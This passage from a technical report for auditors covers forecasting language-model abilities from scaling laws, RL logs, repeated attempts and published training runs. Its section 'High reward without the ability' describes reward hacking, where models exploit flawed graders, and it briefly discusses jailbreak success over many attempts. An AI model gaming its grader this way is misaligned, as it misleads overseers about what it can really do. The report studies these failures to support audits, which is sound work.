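where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. The fit used about a twentieth of the compute of the largest model. For the average over 17 tasks, the forecasts of that model's error rate were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% on the three datasets. These are percentages of the error rate itself, so a 10% miss on a true error rate of 40% is 4 points.

On four individual tasks, the forecast errors ranged from 1.92% to 81.96%. The largest was on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Bhagia and colleagues predicted HellaSwag performance well by using the loss on its right answers. Averaging across tasks helps because a forecast that is too high on one task can offset one that is too low on another. For the same reason, a good forecast of the average is of little use to an auditor worried about one particular ability. If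 a model went from 0% to 100% on one task out of 17, the average would change by only about 6 percentage points.

The most accurate of these forecasts depended heavily on the largest of the six models. When Gadre and colleagues left that model out of the second fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 points.

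*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to read.

This figure is the share of tasks on which the results lay close to a simple curve, not a success rate for forecasts, and it doesn't contradict the good forecasts of the average. All the models were small, and some tasks may have looked irregular because none of the models could do them yet. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that any biases in the earlier studies carry over to their re-analysis, which reuses those studies' results. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better ways of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable.

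The 39% figure mainly gives auditors a reason to ask for results on each task. A developer that reports a smooth trend on its chosen tests should also have to list the tests it left out.

### When equal loss means equal ability

In the second step of a forecast, the forecaster assumes that a model will score the same as earlier models with the same loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that this assumption can fail when the models learned from different data. They compared models that Gadre's team had trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes computer code. The test was CoQA, a set of questions about written passages. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on text in 100 programming languages. Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA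 scores, and differed only in the text used to measure loss.

For its size, a model trained on C4 is probably bad at predicting code, so if its loss on code matches that of a RedPajama model, it is likely stronger in other respects. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model had close results on OpenAI's code, but for the same reason, this would show that they are equally able only if they had learned from similar data.

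Adding task-like data, especially late in pretraining, can also change what a loss figure means. In an experiment, Meta added the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, to the last stage of pretraining. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 improved by 24.0% on separate GSM8K questions and by 6.4% on MATH. The 405-billion-weight model hardly improved, so extrapolating from the smaller model would have overestimated the benefit.

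Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data it actually used for this stage. A developer that included them could raise its model's test scores with very little text, and the average loss would hardly change. To rule this out, an auditor would need a list of the data used in each stage, and could also test the model on new questions of the same kind.

There is also evidence that loss is a very good guide to ability when the training data stays the same. A 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, cited in Lourie and colleagues' later paper on small-scale experiments, found that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their pretraining loss is equal, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokenizer. Du and colleagues' results agree with this. A developer can therefore rely on loss to compare two designs trained on the same data, but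 has much less reason to rely on it when a new model is trained on new data, as is usually the case.

Even with the same training and validation text, details of the test can change the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in the study that used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A developer could likewise make a rising ability look flat by showing an auditor only models with similar losses.

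### Written answers and longer prompts

The forecasts so far are mostly for tests with listed options. Auditors care more about what a model can write, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts for that. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. For k attempts, their formula is

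−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and the three constants depend on k. Unlike OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, it has a constant, E₀, for failures that more compute does not remove, and it uses the ordinary average of the pass rates.

On GSM8K, forecasts for the largest model were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit needed models with at least about a thirtieth. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated over a factor of 1,000 in compute. Within the reliable range, forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were off by about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so a true pass rate of 5% would be forecast as between 3.7% and 6.7%.

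Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted a model's pass rates from the probability it assigns to reference solutions. The constants in their formula stayed stable even when they fitted it to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But the formula uses the target model's own probabilities for those solutions, so a developer that hasn't trained that model yet has to forecast them first.

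A forecast of this kind also applies only to one recipe. For a single attempt, the fitted E₀ on GSM8K was about 2, so under the formula no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or about 14%. Fine-tuned Llama 3 models scored between 84.5% and 96.8%. The formula does not account for their different training data, post-training, or prompt with worked examples.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tried to account for the prompt. They gave models up to 511 worked examples before each question and fitted

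score = (1 − e^(−aC^α)) × (1 − e^(−bn^β))

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens and a, b, α and β are constants. Each factor rises towards 1, so a long prompt does little for a weak model. A further term sends the score to zero when the prompt exceeds the model's limit.

They fitted the formula to 12 versions of two Llama 2 models. On those same versions, the average errors were 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger Llama 2 70B, which was not part of the fit, no error exceeded 0.031. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the common-sense forecast was too low by 0.26. The two models used in the fit differed in compute by only a factor of two, so the fit provided little information about the effect of compute, and even less about other developers' training data. The low errors on the 12 versions mainly show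 that the formula describes the effect of prompt length well.

### Forecasts made partway through a run

Once a run has started, a forecaster can use the model's own early results. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to do this. It takes the test scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the model's loss on each of 256,000 tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. They trained it on 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights.

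Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average. The usual S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy was off by 3.56 points, although Hu and colleagues gave it the true average loss at each later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would not have. The table gives average errors in points on five of the tests, including two versions of NeuNeu with less information about loss:

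| Test | Constant guess | S-shaped curve | Early scores only | Early scores and average loss | Early scores and loss on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The constant guess is the average score on each test in the training data. On MMLU and BoolQ, the S-shaped curve predicted scores only slightly better than this guess, even when given the exact loss.

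On eight of the ten main tests, the version of NeuNeu that saw only early scores did better than the version that also saw the average loss. Adding the loss on each token improved the forecast on all ten. So once an auditor has a run's early test scores, the loss curve may add little or nothing, but the unaveraged losses are still useful. They are also easy to save, because the developer already computes them before averaging.

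NeuNeu was still the best method on runs from other model families, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The S-shaped curve did about four times worse on those runs than on runs like the ones used to fit it. NeuNeu also gives intervals that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and they contained it 77.6% of the time. Even with intervals this accurate, an auditor who followed 66 tasks should expect about 15 results to fall outside them.

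A forecast made 20% of the way through a large run may come too late, because the model may already be dangerous by then, but it can still help the developer decide whether to continue. The forecast also depends on informative early scores, so it is unlikely to help with a task on which the model fails every time until late in training.

### Forecasts from published scores

Outsiders can also forecast without any logs, by looking for patterns in the published scores of many models. According to Lourie, Hu and Cho, Ruan and colleagues (2024) inferred hidden variables that stand in for scale. *Sloth* (2024) predicts scores on several benchmarks across model families, and it lists fine-tuned models as well as base models. Including fine-tuned models is an advantage over a ladder of small runs, which usually gives no information about the finished product. But Bhagia and colleagues consider the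 cross-family approach less accurate for a developer planning a single model family.

Because model scores are published, anyone can publish a forecasting formula and test it on models released later. *Performance Law of Large Language Models* (2024) adds cases of models released after its method came out and concludes that the method generalises well to them. This is better evidence than a backtest, but the researchers who proposed the method also chose the cases and judged the results. A fair test would include every model released after a stated date.

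Montgomery and colleagues derived their formula from Llama 2 models, and nine of its twelve forecasts for the newer Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models were too low. These results and Patel and Han's experiments with newer training data suggest that developers had found ways to get better performance from the same compute. A trend based on older models' compute won't account for such gains until someone updates it.

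An auditor can compare a developer's forecast with even a rough one made from public scores. If the developer's forecast uses private logs but is no more accurate than one an outsider could make without them, its success is weak evidence that the developer understands its own training.

### Forecasts an auditor could enforce

An auditor could reasonably hold a developer to a forecast of a base model's score on a large test if small models trained with the same recipe already do better than guessing. The largest of these small models should have been trained with at least a hundredth of the new model's compute. The developer would have to specify the training data and the intermediate quantity in advance, along with the details missing from the GPT-4 forecasts. If it changed the training data during the run, it would have to repeat at least some of the small runs with the new data and issue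 a second forecast, while keeping the first on record.

The allowed error should be based on the developer's own history. The developer could use the same method to forecast its previous model's scores from smaller models alone, then report the error on every test. Judging by the OLMo 2 results, three points would be a fair allowance on tests like HellaSwag and PIQA, but Meta's single chart is the only comparable published evidence for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The allowance also has to account for the size of the test, because a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score anywhere from 46% to 54% on 500 questions.

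The developer could also commit to an average over a named list of tasks, as long as it also reports each task separately. An auditor should treat a large miss on a single task as a reason to investigate, since even careful forecasters have missed by 10 points.

For dangerous abilities, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The forecasts for Llama 3, for OLMo 2 on both ARC tests, and for most of the newer models in Montgomery's test were too low. A more useful approach would be for the developer to commit to a ceiling, such as "this model will solve no more than 20% of these hacking tasks", and test checkpoints against it during the run. If the model exceeded the ceiling, the developer would have to stop and test it more thoroughly. But if every small model fails the task, the developer cannot justify a ceiling from its scaling runs alone.

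Any such commitment would also have to cover more than pretraining, because a developer's base model could match every forecast and the released product could still score far higher. Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores for models that had not yet finished all their pretraining stages, and Gadre and colleagues did not study fine-tuning.

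## Capability gained after pretraining through reinforcement learning and inference compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) and inference compute both improve results after the pretraining log ends, so an auditor with a complete loss curve may still be unable to tell how good the finished product is at mathematics. Developers also keep logs of RL, but these are harder to interpret because the developer chose the tasks and built the grader behind the scores.

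### What an RL log records

In pretraining, every token has a right answer, so the software can compute a loss for each one. In RL, the model writes its own attempts and a grader scores each attempt as a whole. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of how this works. At each training step, the software picked 32 questions and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Simple rules awarded points for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The software then compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question:

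A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

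The advantages for a question always add up to zero, so the quantity the software optimises is close to zero at the start of each step, however good or bad the model is. An auditor therefore can't use it the way they would a pretraining loss. Developers instead watch the average reward, the success rate on held-out questions and the length of the answers.

The average reward can also mislead, because developers change the questions during a run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) recommends permanently dropping any question that the model already answers correctly at least 90% of the time. Suppose a model gets half its questions right 95% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. Its average success rate is 65%, but after the developer drops the easy half, the log shows 35% for the same model. A useful RL curve therefore has to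 be measured on a fixed set of questions.

### Large gains from one base model

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples. The model solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, at the start of the run and 77.9% by the end. Pretraining had finished before the run began, so the pretraining loss record is the same for the model at both points. The run took 10,400 steps and about 101,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

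The model probably didn't get this gain by memorising the contest problems, because DeepSeek took its mathematical RL questions only from competitions before 2023. The model also improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, its accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

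DeepSeek also built two finished products on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that learned from both worked examples and RL. *DeepSeek-R1* compares them on many tests, including these:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests (share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
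| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions about format) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The largest gains came in mathematics and contest programming, for which DeepSeek had tens of thousands of RL questions with automatically checkable answers. DeepSeek says it had very little RL data for software engineering, where the gain was much smaller. An auditor guessing which abilities had improved would learn more from the list of RL tasks than from the pretraining loss.

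In the published curve, scores and answer lengths also rise sharply at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. An auditor without a record of that change could easily mistake the jump for the sudden emergence of an ability. DeepSeek also reports that the model began to use the word "wait" much more often after about step 8,000, and interprets this as a sign that the model had learned a new way of reflecting on its work. The longer limit may partly explain the increase.

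Accounts differ on the end point of the curve. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which appeared a month after DeepSeek's release, gives R1-Zero's final AIME score as 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The figure may have changed between versions of DeepSeek's paper. An auditor would want each score tied to a particular checkpoint and set of test settings.

### How far ahead RL progress can be forecast

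DeepSeek tried its method on a smaller model first and found the results promising, but its paper describes no numerical forecast for the large one. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, carried out the first large study of whether such forecasts are possible. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights learning to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out questions, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

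R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the success rate at that point. R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results when extended to 100,000. The same method worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, where the curve was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and checked at 45,000.

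These forecasts were easier than they sound because little improvement remained to be predicted. With the constants fitted to the longest run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points, and a forecaster who assumed no further progress would have been nearly right. For Scout, the forecast covered the range from 90% to 98% of the gain, or at most about 6 points. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction.

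The choice of formula affected the prediction more. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the model's success rate was levelling off near 65%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's predicted maximum to 74%. The S-shaped curve predicted a maximum of 64.5% with or without those hours.

Khatri and colleagues also studied which decisions change the ceiling and which change only how quickly a model approaches it. The figures for the ceiling are success rates on the held-out questions:

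| Change to the training recipe | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe, with little effect in the final one |
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | Large rise in the ceiling in an early recipe, with little effect in the final one |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, but ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645 |
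| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | Slower start, but ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645 |
| A larger model (Scout) | Ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.710 |
| How to average the loss, scale the advantages or penalise long answers | Mainly a change in speed |

Longer answers and larger batches both slow early progress in RL training, so a run that looks worse at first can finish ahead. An auditor who compares two RL curves after a few thousand GPU-hours may misjudge which model will end up more capable.

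The forecasts also work only for stable recipes. The recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that at their usual batch size, training typically broke down when 10–15% of answers were cut off. In their final recipe, the figure stayed below 5% for most of the run. This share is easy to log, and an auditor could use it as an early sign that a forecast is about to fail.

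An independent test a year later had more mixed results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Besides the S-shaped curve, they tried a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score:

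R(C) = R₀ + k × log(C/C_ref)

k sets the size of the gain and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported gains of this form in 2026 for the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The two formulas are almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, but this one has no ceiling.

The formula without a ceiling fitted the mathematics-only run better, while the S-shaped curve fitted the mixed run better because that run levelled off. A developer could not have known from the first 200 steps which formula to choose. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts for mathematics tests, but their forecasts for programming and planning were much less reliable. Khatri and colleagues had checked their main forecasts on questions from the same collection as the training questions, which is an easier test.

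All of these forecasts extend a run that has already started. Khatri and colleagues leave the harder problem, predicting a large model's RL results from smaller models, to future work. A 2026 study by Tan and colleagues, which Cheng and colleagues cite, examines how RL scales with model size, data and compute together, but only in mathematics. For now, an auditor could reasonably ask a developer to register an RL forecast partway through a run and update it when the recipe changes, but would have little basis for demanding an accurate forecast before the run starts.

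### High reward without the ability

RL strengthens whatever the grader rewards. If the grader has a flaw, the model can raise its score by exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model solves half of its programming tasks, and on 40% of the rest it writes code that passes the tests without doing the job. Its average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.70. The log would look the same if the model really solved 70% of the tasks.

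DeepSeek observed reward hacking while training R1. It rewarded helpful answers using a grader model trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. In one experiment, the grader's reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at Codeforces problems. DeepSeek responded by using such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. It had already avoided model-based graders for reasoning tasks because it found them easy to exploit in long runs.

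Graders that follow fixed rules are safer but can still be wrong. DeepSeek didn't have the official tests for many of its programming problems, so it had one of its older models generate new ones. It kept the tests that correct programs passed and that caught known incorrect ones, but a program with a new kind of mistake could still pass. R1's RL data also included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would earn the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

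An auditor could check how much of a rise in reward reflects real improvement by reading a random sample of highly rewarded attempts and scoring saved checkpoints with a grader not used in training. If the two graders agree early in the run but disagree later, the model has probably learned something about the training grader. An auditor who receives only the average reward can't make this comparison.

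A reward curve can overstate progress even without cheating. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on held-out questions of the training type kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one got better while the other got worse. An auditor worried about hacking skills therefore has to test for them directly rather than infer them from the reward on mathematics.

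### What repeated attempts add

A model's success rate also depends on how much computation it gets when someone uses it. One way to spend more is to let it try again. If the probability of success on one attempt is p, the probability of failure is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

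If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in 10 attempts and 99.4% in 100. A developer who reports that the model succeeds 5% of the time and an attacker who finds that it nearly always succeeds within 100 attempts may therefore both be right.

The formula applies to one problem at a time and can be badly wrong when used with an average over many problems. Two models can both have an average success rate of 5%, even if one has a 5% chance on each problem and the other always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 99.4% of the problems and the second still solves 5%.

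Attempts can also affect one another. A failed break-in may alert the target, which makes the next attempt harder. An agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better each time. If the software always picks the most probable token, a hundred attempts may all produce the same answer.

Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can recognise a success, for instance by running a program. When nobody can check the answers, a developer can take the most common one, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 86.7% without further training. This helps only on problems where the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer.

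On a single problem, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averages over many problems often improve much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe two earlier studies that found this pattern, one on mathematics problems and the other on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. In both, the results for most models followed a power law:

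−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. Once most problems have been solved, the left-hand side is approximately the share that remain unsolved.

The explanation is that the unsolved problems are increasingly the very hard ones. Suppose that near p = 0, the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1). For a large k, a problem with a small p stays unsolved with probability of about e^(−kp). Averaging over all the problems gives

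unsolved share ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × D p^(b−1) dp = D × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

D is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, whose value is also constant once b is fixed. So a mixture of exponential curves produces a power law if enough problems have success rates near zero.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every problem instead had a success rate of 50%, which is the same average, only about 0.1% would remain unsolved after 10 attempts. When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

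Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this explanation with data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. It also explains why one small Llama 3 model was an exception, with a failure rate that fell faster than a power law. That model complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

An auditor could use this relationship to save a lot of computation. Schaeffer and colleagues first estimated the distribution of single-attempt success rates, then calculated what would happen with more attempts. On artificial data where they knew the true value of b, their error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the success rates directly. The usual method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much inference compute to produce equally good estimates. The auditor would need results for each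 problem, because the average alone does not show how many problems have success rates near zero. The method also has to assume a shape for that part of the distribution, because a problem that a model has failed 1,000 times could have a true success rate of one in 2,000 or zero.

### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them easier to draw out

If RL only makes a model more likely to do things it could already do, an auditor could give the base model many attempts at each task to get a rough upper limit on what it will be able to do after RL. That limit is unsafe to rely on if RL can also add abilities, because the trained model could exceed it.

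In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that reinforcement learning (RL) adds nothing fundamentally new. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

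A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, especially if it has many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems they had solved, checking the reasoning. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation, solved problems that the base model could not.

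Other evidence suggests that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Cheng and colleagues tested models on BoxNet, a planning task on which the base model rarely succeeded. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. An auditor who treated the base model's 34.0% as an upper limit would have underestimated the trained model by 17 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 1.5 billion weights and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

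*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. This is good evidence that training that includes RL can extend a model's abilities, but the new abilities may come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

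Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by the strategy they used. Qwen used fewer strategies per question after RL, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

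Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tasks. Given many attempts per problem, RL tends to reduce the number of problems a model can solve when the base model already does well, and to increase it when the base model almost never succeeds. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of RL, both results can occur without the model gaining any new strategies. If a base model uses the right strategy once in 100,000 attempts, it has only a 1% chance of succeeding in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to one in 100, success in the same number of attempts is almost certain. This would look like a new ability to anyone testing with a realistic number of attempts, even though RL had only made an existing strategy more common.

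The practical part of the dispute matters more to an auditor than the philosophical part. Making a model more reliable can itself be dangerous. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, that rises to 67%, even though the model could already do every step before. None of these experiments covers the RL run of a leading commercial model, which may be much longer and include tasks very different from school mathematics.

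### Why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5

Some people use total training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability, and some laws use it to decide which models to regulate. GPT-5 shows how this measure can mislead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Previously, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

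Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes the change to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

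OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that, under pressure from competitors, OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the high-quality training tasks to do so. OpenAI instead applied them to a smaller model, which did better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including programming. Ranking the two models by training compute would give the wrong order for those tasks.

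The total also leaves out a lot of the compute that contributed to the model, because Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. These estimates rely on press reports of OpenAI's spending and projections. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also uses media reports, and finds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. It is also unclear whether a larger model's training should count towards a smaller model's total when the developer uses the larger model to write training data for the smaller one.

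Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further growth would then require bigger training budgets again. Even then, an auditor would need separate figures for pretraining, RL and experiments, because the same total could produce very different models depending on how the developer divided it.

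### RL and inference records an auditor would need

An auditor can't reconstruct an RL run from a reward curve. The most useful additional records are:

| Record | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| All RL tasks, with the dates on which the developer added or dropped them | See which abilities the developer trained, and whether a change in average reward came from a change in the questions |
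| Every version of each grader, with a random sample of scored attempts | Look for reward hacking |
| Results for each question in a fixed held-out set, throughout the run | Check forecasts, and estimate success over many attempts |
| Length limits and the share of answers that reached them | Explain sudden jumps, and spot instability |
| Checkpoints from before, during and after RL | Repeat the tests with a different grader or more attempts |
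| GPU-hours for every RL run, including abandoned ones | Find runs that the developer left out |
| A list of other models that supplied training examples, guidance or grades | Identify abilities that may have come from a stronger model |

The fixed held-out set should include tasks that the developer did not train on, dangerous ones in particular, because progress in one subject is a poor guide to progress in another. A company that reviews its own RL runs for safety would need most of the same records.

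For inference, the developer should report every score with the maximum answer length, the method of choosing the final answer, and the details a task forecast already needs, such as the number of attempts. The developer should give results for a range of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for several answer lengths, so the auditor can see whether performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. That budget should be at least as much as a determined customer could afford. At 10 cents an attempt, an attacker with $1,000 could make 10,000 attempts, far more than a tester who spends $1 on 10.

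## What repeated testing shows in training runs that were published in full

A few developers publish almost everything about their training runs, including the data, the code, the logs and many checkpoints. Anyone can test those checkpoints, so these runs show what an auditor could learn from repeated testing but not from a loss curve.

### What the developers published

Meta released the logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. According to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months and probably more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. These changes had clear effects on the perplexity curve, which an auditor could not explain without the logbook.

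*BLOOM* (2022) reports that one or two GPUs failed each week during the training of a 176-billion-weight model on 384 GPUs. It also reports that training ended before the learning rate had finished falling, because the team had planned the schedule for more text than its budget allowed.

OPT and BLOOM came with few checkpoints, but Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released far more in *Pythia*. They trained models of eight sizes on each of two versions of one dataset, using about 300 billion tokens per model. Within each version, every size was trained on the same text in the same order. A public tool reconstructs each batch, so an auditor can look up exactly what text a Pythia model was trained on between two checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) notes that Pythia also has nine extra runs with different random seeds, which help to separate real patterns from chance.

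The LLM360 project went further by releasing two models with their optimizer states, the extra numbers needed to resume training exactly where it stopped (*LLM360*, 2023). *LLM360 K2* (2025) matches each checkpoint of a later model, with 65 billion weights, to its own section of the training data. The project calls its models "fully auditable" in *Crystal* (2024).

The newest releases also cover post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describe checkpoints from its separate stages, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes the largest of these projects.

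| Release | Size in weights | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 175 billion | Logbook of restarts and manual changes |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | Training logs and some checkpoints |
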